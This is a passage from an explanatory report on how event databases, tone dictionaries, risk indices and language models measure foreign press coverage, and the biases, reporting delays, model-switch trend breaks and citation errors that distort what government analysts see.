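More elaborate corrections may not help much. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005) reviewed research on how newspapers select protests and concluded that the biases are hard to correct, largely because they differ between sources, periods and places. A formula that fits the press of 1985 may therefore be wrong for that of 2013. Beger and colleagues tried to normalise the ICEWS data by each country's total but did not succeed.

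Leetaru's GDELT Project has kept this approach in *Mapping Global Protest Trends 1979-2019 Through One Billion News Articles*, which also plots protests as a percentage of the activity in the news the project monitors. The project acknowledges the wider difficulty in *A Reminder That Our Data-Driven Results Depend On What Data We Look*, a short post about how the same analysis can give wildly different findings on supposedly interchangeable datasets.

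### The software or codebook changes

Schrodt's slides listed a new coding program and machine-translated input among the changes to GDELT planned in 2013. GDELT 2.0 added translation, so a protest reported only in Turkish newspapers could then enter the database. Turkey's protest count could therefore rise even if the number of protests there did not.

The move from ICEWS to POLECAT in 2023 changed both the software and the codebook. The new codebook counts some acts under different headings, so a graph that joins the two databases may jump where they meet. Both databases cover 2018 to March 2023, so analysts can compare their counts for that period. If ICEWS lists 50 protests a month for a country during the overlap and POLECAT lists 80, then 80 protests in POLECAT for May 2023 probably means nothing has changed. Analysts have to work out the ratio between the two counts separately for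 each country and type of event, because new software rarely improves equally on everything.

A cleaner solution is to run the new software over all the old articles. The ICEWS team did something like this when it extended the start of its data from 2001 back to 1991. This method requires an archive of the articles, and news companies' licences often restrict who can have one. Leetaru told Weller and McCubbins in January 2014 that GDELT's licences did not allow it to release the text.

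### The latest weeks are still incomplete

ACLED's researchers add events for months after they happen, as reports reach them. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, measured these delays in Africa. They downloaded the database every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted the week in which each event first appeared.

In the download of 30 June, the week beginning 17 June 2024 had 445 events. By late December, the count for that week had risen to 870. Even if violence had been steady all year, a graph drawn on 30 June would have shown it falling by about half.

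More than half of events appeared within two weeks, about 84% within 20 weeks and about 90% within 100 weeks. The longest delays come largely from bulk uploads of old events. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan from a single source, all of them more than 40 weeks old. The study lists only 1,738 events there for the whole of 2023. Analysts who studied the country's past just before and just after the upload could have obtained quite different histories. Razakason and colleagues removed this batch and another of 885 events in the Democratic Republic of Congo before modelling the delays, because they were interested in recent weeks.

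The delays would be easy to correct if they were the same everywhere, but they vary a lot:

- Protests appeared soonest, perhaps because organisers want publicity. After allowing for differences between countries, battles and violence against civilians were the slowest.
- Events with more deaths appeared sooner.
- Events appeared sooner in democracies than in closed autocracies, and later in autocracies that hold elections.
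- In Sudan, events were most likely to appear in the first five weeks. In Cameroon, the likelihood peaked around week 13.

These differences distort comparisons as well as totals. A country sliding into armed conflict may at first look like one with a lot of demonstrations, because records of the demonstrations reach the database first. A map of the past month will also make Cameroon look calmer relative to Sudan than it is.

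An official can avoid the worst of this by comparing the first count for this week with the first counts for earlier weeks, rather than with their final totals. This only works if somebody saved the earlier downloads, because ACLED's timestamp changes whenever its researchers edit a record.

Epidemiologists also estimate the missing cases, a technique called nowcasting. If the first count usually contains 51% of the final total, a first count of 445 suggests a total of about 870. Razakason and colleagues don't offer such a correction, and they expect it to need separate models for different countries. The correction could also fail when it matters most. If a government shuts down the internet during a crackdown, reports will take longer to arrive and the estimate will be too low, making the country look calmer than it is.

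Automated coding can't remove all of the delay. Software can process a report within minutes, but only after somebody publishes it, and the study's figures don't separate the wait for a report from the wait for a coder. The delay also distorts tests of software. If an agency compares a tool's output for last week with ACLED's, many real events will count as false alarms because ACLED has not yet recorded them.

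Razakason and colleagues stress that the problem affects only real-time use and is negligible once reporting has effectively closed. It therefore matters little to historians, but a crisis desk works almost entirely with the most recent weeks, when reporting is least complete.

### Somebody replaces the language model

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The State Department then moved StateChat, its internal chatbot, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports, citing an internal document, that the chatbot's data had been set back to May 2024. An anonymous source told the outlet that the Claude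 version's training data had run to June 2025. Staff who had set up their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them.

The switch affected most of the department, since the TMF puts adoption of the chat tool at 98% across the department's posts. Other agencies also had to switch, including the Treasury and the federal housing agency, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). Neither Nextgov/FCW nor Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) mentions any test comparing the two models' answers.

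Suppose a monitoring tool switches from a model whose knowledge ends in June 2025 to one whose knowledge ends in May 2024. In May 2024 Bashar al-Assad was president of Syria, and Ahmed al-Sharaa led a rebel group. By June 2025 Assad had fled and al-Sharaa was president. The second model may therefore code an order from al-Sharaa as an act by rebels. Most articles would call him the president, and a good model should follow the article. But if even a few records are wrong, the Syrian government will appear to become less active in the month of the switch, and the rebels more active.

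A new model can also change a trend even if it is no worse than the old one. Suppose a ministry counts hostile articles in a neighbour's press. It reads 1,000 articles a month, and 100 are hostile.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile articles found | 70 | 90 |
| Other articles wrongly flagged | 9 | 36 |
| Total reported | 79 | 126 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The new model's F1 score is slightly higher than the old one's. But switching to it raises the reported number of hostile articles by 59% in a month when the neighbour's press did not change. An agency that compares only the F1 scores will miss this. It needs to run both models on the same articles for a while and compare the totals, which is difficult when it has only a week to drop a supplier.

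An agency's model can change even if its supplier does not. If the agency requests a model by its general name instead of a dated version, the company may switch the agency to a newer version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, roughly the same as guessing, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. Part of the reason was that the June version of GPT-4 was less willing to reason step by step when asked. Both versions are long obsolete and the task has little to do with news, so the figures can't show how much labels drift today, but they show that an update can make a model worse at a particular job even if the company regards it as an improvement.

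Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. In the test by He and colleagues, reversing the order of a codebook's entries changed about a fifth of the answers. Prompts are easy to edit, and a contractor who tidies one up may not think of it as changing the data.

Political decisions about suppliers can be reversed, which makes the resulting series even harder to interpret. In late August 2026, a federal judge ruled the government-wide ban on Anthropic unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). In September the Pentagon still classed the company as a supply chain risk (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). The administration had also put export controls on two newer Anthropic models in June and lifted them a few weeks later. A ministry outside the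 United States that relied on either model might have had to switch models twice that summer.

Newer models cause further breaks in a trend. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models had become available for government work. If the State Department has since moved StateChat to one of them, the tool will probably be much better, but its output will have shifted again within six months.

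### What an agency can't reconstruct later

Whether an agency can untangle these causes afterwards depends on what it kept besides the totals.

| Kept | What the agency can still do |
|---|---|
| Articles, labels and the exact model version | Rerun the old model and measure how much of a change it caused |
| Articles and labels | Recode the whole period with one new model, and have people check the old labels |
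| Model version only | Test the old model on new articles, but not check its past work |
| None of these | Graph the totals |

The articles are more useful to an agency than the model, because the agency can run one model on all of them to build a new series. An agency that has only the model can learn what kinds of mistakes it tends to make, but not which ones it made in a particular month. The supplier may also withdraw the model, and then the agency can't run it even if it knows exactly which version it used.

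Recoding can introduce an error of its own, because a newer model's training data may cover what happened next. A model trained on data up to 2025 may rate November 2024 reports of a rebel advance in Syria as more serious than people did at the time. The new series would then make the warning signs look clearer than they were, which matters if the agency wants to know whether its system could have predicted Assad's fall.

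An agency that stores only links to articles, and not their text, will lose some of its evidence every year. When Wang and colleagues checked GDELT's protest records, about a fifth no longer had a working link. The losses probably won't be random, since small local outlets may be more likely to disappear than news agencies.

Suppose a foreign minister asks in 2028 whether a neighbour's press turned hostile in March 2026. The ministry changed its model that month, added 40 outlets that spring and kept only the monthly totals. Its analysts can see the jump on the graph, but they cannot tell how much of it is due to more hostile coverage, the new outlets or the new model.

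## What does a tone score measure?

A tone score is the oldest automated way to measure whether a neighbour's press has turned hostile. GDELT gives one to every article it processes. The software looks up each word in a dictionary of positive and negative words, counts the matches of each kind, and compares the two totals.

GDELT doesn't publish its software, but Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, approximates the calculation like this:

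tone = 100 × (positive words − negative words) ÷ all words

An article of 120 words with three positive and six negative words scores 100 × (3 − 6) ÷ 120, or −2.5. In theory the scale runs from −100 to +100, but most articles fall between −10 and +10, according to the ONS. The tone in an event record is the average for all articles that mention the event in the 15-minute update in which it first appears, so it mostly reflects the earliest reports.

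### An earthquake and a threat can score alike

Suppose a newspaper prints three 120-word articles about a neighbouring country. The table lists the words that a typical dictionary might count in each.

| Article | Positive words | Negative words | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic report on an earthquake there | help, hope, generous | killed, destroyed, injured, tragedy, grief, victims | −2.5 |
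| Editorial threatening to attack it | victory, proud, strong | enemy, attack, punish, destroy, threat, aggression | −2.5 |
| Report celebrating a missile test meant to frighten it | success, proud, powerful, victory, glorious | enemy, threat | +2.5 |

The sympathetic report and the threat get the same score, and the missile test looks like the friendliest of the three. An official who read the most negative articles first would reach the one about the missile test last.

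A tone score mainly reflects an article's subject and vocabulary. Journalists need negative words to describe a flood or a recession, whatever they think of the country where it happened. A government can also plan an attack while its newspapers cover other subjects, and readers may disagree with what they read. Where the state controls the press, a sudden change in tone towards a neighbour could be a real signal, but someone would still have to read the articles to find out whether the cause was a threat or an earthquake. A country's average score also depends on the mix of outlets included.

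Most dictionary methods also ignore word order, so "The rebels attacked the army" and "the army attacked the rebels" get the same score. *Four Best Practices for Measuring News Sentiment Using ‘Off-the-Shelf’ Dictionaries* (Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2021) points out that one widely used dictionary lists "trump" as a positive word, because of the verb and the playing card. A program that ignores capital letters and grammar will count every mention of President Trump's name as positive.

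The GDELT Project's *Data Format Codebook V 1.03* (2013) recommends tone as a proxy for an event's impact, on the grounds that a riot covered in a slightly negative tone was probably minor and one covered in an extremely negative tone was far more serious. That would work if all journalists described riots the same way, but a serious riot in a country with a cautious press would look minor. A later codebook, which Zocca (2020) reproduces in *gdelt-0.1.0.0*, says the database captures "how the world is feeling" about events, but counting words in news articles can't show that.

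### The Goldstein scale scores the act

Unlike tone, the Goldstein score does not depend on an article's wording. Goldstein (1992), in *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, used a small panel of international relations academics to assign a value to each type of event, so that researchers could add up two countries' actions toward each other and plot the totals as a single line.

This scale separates the three articles that tone scores fail to distinguish. The table of values, *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*, assigns +3.4 to extending condolences, −7.0 to a specific threat of force, and −7.6 to a display of armed force. It assigns −10 to a military attack and +8.3 to giving military aid.

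A Goldstein score is wrong whenever the software picks the wrong type of event, as GDELT's often does. Adding up scores can also hide a crisis. If one government attacks another and then praises it three times in the same month, the total is −10 + (3 × 3.4), or +0.2, which looks like an ordinary month. Goldstein's panel scored the categories of an older codebook, WEIS, so databases that use a newer one have had to match its categories to the old ones.

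GDELT Cloud, a commercial service, describes one attempt to do better in *Event Coding*. It keeps the Goldstein score but adds a magnitude from 0 to 10. For violent events, a language model reads the number of deaths from the text and a fixed formula, 2 + 2 × log₁₀(deaths), converts it to a magnitude, so one death gives 2 and 1,000 deaths give 8. When the company coded the same 59 events three times, the magnitudes varied enough that it tells users to ignore any difference of less than 0.72 between single events. It calls its scores "rubric scores, not measurements", which would be a sensible label for tone scores too.

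### Can anyone reproduce GDELT's tone?

Because GDELT's software is secret, outsiders can't check how it reached a particular score. Klimin wrote an open-source imitation, ran it on articles that GDELT had already scored, and compared the two sets of scores.

In October 2026 Klimin tried 577,221 web addresses from GDELT's records for 2020 to 2025, and 54% no longer yielded usable text. After Klimin removed duplicates and pages that were not in English, 193,550 articles remained, about a third of the total. The share remaining was 27% for 2020 and 43% for 2025.

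For the remaining articles, the imitation's scores differed from GDELT's by 1.79 points on average, which is large given that GDELT's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.9. The concordance coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of scores match and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.75. When Klimin sorted the scores into positive, negative and neutral (between −0.5 and +0.5), the two programs agreed on 70.5% of articles. For about 95% of articles, the gap was at most about five points in either direction, so one program could rate an article mildly negative and the other mildly positive.

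The errors were larger for articles that Klimin had translated into English. They averaged 2.10 points for Spanish, 2.40 for French, 2.56 for Russian, 2.61 for German and 2.64 for Chinese. Klimin had only about 500 articles in each language and used different translation software from GDELT's, which may account for some of the gap.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because publishers edit pages after GDELT has processed them. Among 54,485 English articles whose title and length still matched GDELT's record, the average error fell to 1.47.

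These figures measure how well an outsider can reproduce GDELT's scores, not whether the scores are valid (whether they measure hostility or anything else an official cares about). Klimin tuned the imitation's word lists to match GDELT's scores on a separate set of articles. A perfect copy would still give both the earthquake report and the threat a score of −2.5.

Klimin concludes that tone suits averages over many articles better than comparisons between single ones. The errors above and below GDELT's score mostly cancelled out, leaving an average difference of only 0.22 points. But an average can also change because the selection of articles has changed. GDELT collected nothing from 14 June to 2 July 2025, and *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) filled the gap with 281,620 articles from web archives. In a test on a week when GDELT had worked normally, the scores for articles found in both collections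 differed by 1.69 points, about as much as before. However, the archives held a different selection of articles, and Klimin warns that the recovered data has a different spread of tone from GDELT's. An analyst who combined the two datasets could mistake that difference for a change in the news.

### How dictionaries compare with human readers

To find out whether a tone score is valid, researchers need people to read the same texts. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (Van Atteveldt et al., 2021) made this comparison using Dutch headlines about the economy. Trained coders and paid crowd workers gave the best results. Machine-learning classifiers trained on labelled headlines came next, and none of the dictionaries was acceptably valid. Headlines are a hard test for a dictionary because they may contain only one of its words, or none. The study also predates the current generation of language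 models.

The choice of dictionary can also decide a study's conclusion. Chan and colleagues computed 37 dictionary scores for a large collection of news and compared each with the US president's approval rating. The strength and statistical significance of the relationship depended on which score they used, so an official who relies on one dictionary can't see how the result would change with another.

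Van der Veen and Bleich (2024) defend dictionaries in *The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning*. They accept that dictionaries may perform somewhat worse, but argue that they work across subjects without retraining. Their method averages several general dictionaries, which should dilute an oddity like "trump", and they report that it does well against machine-learning and language-model alternatives. A dictionary also gives the same text the same score every time, which matters to an agency that has just had to change its language model. These are good reasons to use a dictionary to track how negative coverage is, but none of them helps a dictionary tell sympathy from hostility.

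The GDELT Project has tested its tone score only against other software. In *GEG*, it compared seven dictionary scores, including its own, with Google's neural sentiment scores for 69 million English articles from 2017 to 2019. The highest correlation with Google's scores was 0.5 for single articles and 0.82 for daily averages. When Google's software gave an article a positive or negative score, GDELT's tone score had the same sign about 90% of the time. The two tended to disagree on mixed stories, such as a report on Ebola that also praised new medicines.

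The higher daily figure is less reassuring than it looks, because both programs will give a low average on a day when a disaster fills the news, even if neither measures how the writers feel about the country concerned.

### Language models can be asked a better question

An official usually wants to know an article's stance, meaning whether it favours or opposes a particular target. A language model can code stance if its instructions define the target. For example, the codebook in *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) gives a model one sentence from a speech, the sentences before and after it for context, and the name of a country. The model codes the speaker's stance towards that country's government as +1, 0 or −1. Ceremonial goodwill counts as favourable, so a message of sympathy after an earthquake should score +1 however many deaths it mentions.

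A small model came fairly close to human readers in labelling news about the war in Ukraine. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people and Microsoft's phi-4 labelled 150 passages as for something, against it or neither. The two people agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, while phi-4 agreed with them at 0.62 and 0.58. The paper recommends using the model's labels for broad comparisons and human review where the stakes are high.

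Many errors involve neutral articles. *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation* (2026) tested whether a model judges the stance of Korean news better if it is also given a picture generated from the article. Adding the picture turned 55 correct answers into wrong ones, 51 of them for neutral articles, which the model mostly relabelled as supportive. In a ministry's monitoring tool, such errors would make a neighbour's press look friendlier than it is. The paper also tested translations into English, Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic, and warns that translation may remove implicit cues to stance in the Korean text.

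Results vary by language. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on short texts that were not specifically news. The table shows the percentage each got right.

| Language | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 95.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| English | 77.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Norwegian | 85.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| Russian | 92.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both scored higher than people in English and Norwegian but not in Arabic or Russian. The scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 texts per language, so GPT-5 trailed people in Russian by about two texts and GPT-4.1 by about seven. Both models are more than a year old, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

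Another test used 2,700 financial tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish. GPT-5's labels had an agreement score of 0.80 with the majority vote of three human readers, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 between the readers themselves. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) treats this as evidence of near-human reliability. The comparison gives the model a slight advantage, because a majority vote is more consistent than any one reader's labels. The test also had no neutral tweets, which are probably the hardest to label.

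The wording of the instructions also affects the score. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) used models to label 2.06 million news articles about science. GPT-4o-mini rated more of them positive when the prompt didn't define the categories. An agency that adds definitions halfway through a year could therefore record a sudden drop in positive coverage even if the coverage itself hadn't changed.

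A language model's scores may also reflect biases from its training. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), which compares a language-model system with GDELT, warns that a model may already associate a politician with good or bad things before it reads the article. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) found that models from different countries differed systematically in how they rated the quality and subjectivity of news. The system that coded the American speeches used Qwen, a Chinese model, so a similar bias could have affected its labels. A dictionary has biases too, but anyone can check the word list for them.

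### Indices that policymakers use

Some organisations combine tone with the amount of coverage into a risk index. According to *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk* (2025), BBVA Research, part of the Spanish bank BBVA, multiplies GDELT's tone for articles on conflict by their share of all coverage. It then reverses the sign so that a higher number means more risk. A tone of −3 and a share of 2% therefore give the same risk score as a tone of −6 and a share of 1%. If the average tone rose above zero, say because newspapers were celebrating a victory, more coverage of the war would lower the measured risk.

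The best-known index does not measure tone. In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2019), Caldara and Iacoviello, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, searched 11 American, British and Canadian newspapers for phrases such as "military threat" and calculated the share of articles that contained them. The European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have used the index to track geopolitical risk.

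Caldara and Iacoviello also had people read more than 16,000 articles to audit their index, a far more thorough check than most such measures get. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) reports that, for the version published in 2022, 21% of the articles the index counted were not about geopolitical risk, while 2.6% of those it left out were. Out of 1,000 articles, the index counted 33, of which 26 were about geopolitical risk, and left out 967, of which about 25 were too. Its precision was therefore 79%, but its recall was only about 51%. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) reused the audit's labels and likewise found that the index substantially underestimates risk, because many relevant articles don't contain the chosen phrases. The index can still show trends if it always misses about the same share of relevant articles.

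Iacoviello and Tong replaced the phrases with GPT-4o-mini, which reads the headline and first 2,000 characters of each article and rates its geopolitical risk from 0 to 1. About 5% of all articles score above 0.5, close to the 5.1% that the audit implies, though these may not be the same articles. Iacoviello and Tong acknowledge that the new method is less transparent than a list of phrases.

Even a perfect version would measure what newspapers write about. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) compared the older index with a measure built from events and weighted by the size of the economies involved, and found a correlation of only 0.28. The index rose sharply for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while the other measure barely moved because Iraq produced about 0.1% of the world's output. Neither is wrong, since the index tracks newspaper attention and the other measure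 tracks economic weight. But the index covers newspapers in three English-speaking countries, so the minister can't use it to learn how the neighbour's own press is writing.

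## What errors appear when a language model writes the briefing?

A ministry that wants to know how a neighbour's press is writing about it can ask a language model for a written answer instead of using scores. Any mistakes in the search, translation or writing then reach the official in the same fluent prose as accurate findings.

A language model writing a briefing can misquote people, get their motives wrong, or link a sentence to an article that doesn't support it. A row in an event database avoids these errors because it contains no quotations or motives, and its link leads to the article that the software coded.

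### How often AI answers about news go wrong

One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers.

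| Serious fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing, such as a link that doesn't support the claim | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Wrong quotations | 12% of the 1,053 answers with quotations |

Gemini raised the average considerably, with serious faults in 76% of its answers compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Each broadcaster had also asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster but linking to another outlet or to nothing. An official's question might not prompt that error. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since the EBU (2025) and its members are pressing regulators to act on how AI companies handle news.

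AI assistants did worst on changing stories and disputed claims, which make up much of what a foreign ministry asks about. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a serious fault, as did 46% of answers about why the United States had bombed Yemen, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

The EBU hoped to repeat the research regularly, but there seems to have been no later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU event that July, still quotes the 2025 figures.

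### Statements that no source supports

A language model produces likely text, so when its sources leave a gap, it may write something plausible to fill it. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini answered that he was described as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", a phrase that does not appear in the source it linked.

Models also alter real quotations. The European Parliament had said of Turkey that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet". This changed a refusal to bargain into a judgement on Turkey's record, which a diplomat would answer differently.

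Invented explanations are harder to spot than invented quotations. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the American attempt to ban TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Most names and numbers were right, but the models added their own interpretations. One ChatGPT answer presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that does not appear in the document it cited. In a briefing, foreign ministry officials would read that claim as a finding about American motives.

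NotebookLM, which ties its answers to passages in the documents, made unsupported statements in 13% of its answers, compared with 40% for each of the other tools. The sample was small, and one person marked all the answers.

*A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes the published test closest to a government briefing. Annotators judged 86.3% of the answers relevant. In the others, the model typically answered without enough information, often stating that the sources were unclear and then speculating anyway. Models made a similar error when they filled in casualty figures that the articles lacked.

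### Citations that don't support the sentence

A model may combine several articles into one sentence and then link to only one of them, or link to a page on the right subject that lacks the fact in question. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the figures in the answer appeared in neither of its two sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations".

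*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model acted as a research agent, a program that searches the web repeatedly and writes a report with links. For each cited sentence, software fetched the page, and another language model judged whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the results for five of the models.

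| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the subject | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

An official who clicked a few links would nearly always find a working page about the right subject, and might check no further. The newer Claude Opus and GPT-5 models in the table also did worse than the older ones.

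Letting a model search more can make its citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still on the subject.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem. If a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. Longer reports may contain more such sentences, which could explain part of the fall. When uncertain, the judging model also marked claims as unsupported. The researchers, who work for the consultancy PwC, reviewed only 50 to 100 judgements by hand.

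In the humanitarian test, people checked 1,146 citations and classed 5.1% as incorrect and 3.0% as hallucinated. The gap between this combined 8% and about 50% is too wide for the choice of model alone to explain, and much of it probably comes from differences in tasks and marking rules. An agency would have to measure the error rate of its own tool.

Models may be poor at checking references too. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a test in which 13 models judged whether each of 100 academic references was valid. Half were valid, so guessing would have scored about 50%, but the models averaged 38%. Checking a claim against the text of a page is a different task and may be easier.

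Intelligence analysts can't report anything without knowing its source. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tried to make summaries easier to trace by having software pick out the most important sentences before a model rewrote them. Analysts found that the matching source passages fully supported 58.9% of the rewritten sentences about disasters, and at least 74% of those for newswire and cyber-threat reports. This method did better than letting the model summarise freely. The percentages are out of date because the model was GPT-3.5, tested in 2023. Keeping the summary close to the original wording should still make it easier to check.

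*Attributable by Construction* (2026) points out that a citation passing all these checks shows only that the source supports the sentence, and the source may be wrong.

### A claim loses its speaker

Models sometimes leave out who made a claim. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was matching the tariffs of its trading partners. Copilot gave this as fact, but it was the White House's explanation, and several economists had rejected it. Copilot also told Czech Radio that NATO membership provided the best security guarantees in modern history, without saying that this was a Czech politician's opinion from an interview.

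A language model can report an opinion without saying whose it is, an error Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. In their test, the model turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes the model kept a phrase such as "is seen as" but left out who saw it that way.

Attribution is usually lost in the writing, because "the defence ministry said" is an easy phrase to cut when shortening a text. Translation can also remove it. German newspapers often mark reported speech only by the form of the verb. "Die Lage sei stabil" means that someone says the situation is stable, and translating it as "the situation is stable" removes the only sign that this is a claim.

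For a ministry that monitors foreign media, the speaker is often the most important part of a report. "The border is calm" means one thing from a local reporter and another from the army that has just moved troops there. Leaving out the speaker also makes propaganda harder to recognise. Chatbots do draw on sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), which covers research by Reporters Without Borders.

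A briefing written by a language model might give the subject of John Kerry's complaint but present his view of Russia as fact, without attributing it to him. Event records have the opposite weakness. The row for this complaint recorded Kerry as the speaker but left out the subject.

### Old news and merged reports

In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of Francis's death. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the country's legislative elections, Copilot gave the result from 2024 instead of the result of the election held a month earlier.

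A model can report old news as current when its search ranks an outdated page above a recent one. Copilot relied on a 2006 article when it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The error can also come from the model's training text, which may contain years of articles calling Francis the pope and few or none about his successor, Leo. Event software makes a similar mistake when it records an anniversary article as a new march, but an analyst can check that record's date against the article.

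A language model can merge separate reports when it writes one account from several. Reports of the Myanmar earthquake gave different death tolls on different days, and Yle noted that assistants often combined articles published at different times. Some answers also cited an early US Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The survey had given a 35% chance that the toll would fall in that range, but Perplexity presented the range as figures awaiting official confirmation.

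A summary can hide a conflict between reports even when every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose a government says that 12 of its soldiers died in a clash, and the rebels say they killed 60. A summary that reads "at least 12 soldiers died" is true on either account, but it leaves out the dispute, which may be what the embassy most needs to know.

### Most wrong answers begin with the search

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of how well chatbots answer questions about current events. On each of 14 days in February 2026, a model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about that day's articles from six BBC services (English for the US and Canada, French for Africa, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Six chatbots then answered the questions with web search switched on.

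The four best chatbots scored between 90.4% and 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0%. These scores overstate how accurate the tools would be when writing a briefing, because the test gave them five possible answers to choose from. When the researchers repeated the test on one day in April without the options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

They also had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

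- The search found nothing useful (38.8%).
- The search found a different article on the same subject, with different details (32.7%).
- The chatbot's answer was in the wrong format (9.2%).
- The chatbot ignored the evidence and relied on its own reasoning or prior beliefs (8.2%).
- The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place (4.5%).
- The chatbot misread the right article (3.3%).
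- The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information (1.8%).
- The chatbot dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" (1.5%).

The second cause is particularly hard to catch by checking a briefing's sources. A BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but the chatbots answered from English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%. An official who clicked the link would find that the source supported the answer. The English figure might be right for another year or definition, but it is the wrong answer for a ministry that wants to know what the Hindi press is reporting.

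Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other five services. The models wrote Hindi fluently, but for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The test may have widened the gap, because BBC Hindi carries more local news, which the models did worse on in every language, and because all the searches came from servers in the United States.

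Language models may do worse in languages with much less text online than Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, but Suzgun and colleagues did not test any such languages. In the EBU and BBC study, the Georgian broadcaster GPB found that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when its journalists asked for Georgian sources. Answers in English were also more likely to include at least one link.

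The choice of chatbot affects which news outlets an official reads. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. This difference may come less from search quality than from the law, since the BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages and some companies respect this more than others. An agency that changes its model can therefore change its mix of sources without anyone editing a source list.

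### When the question is wrong

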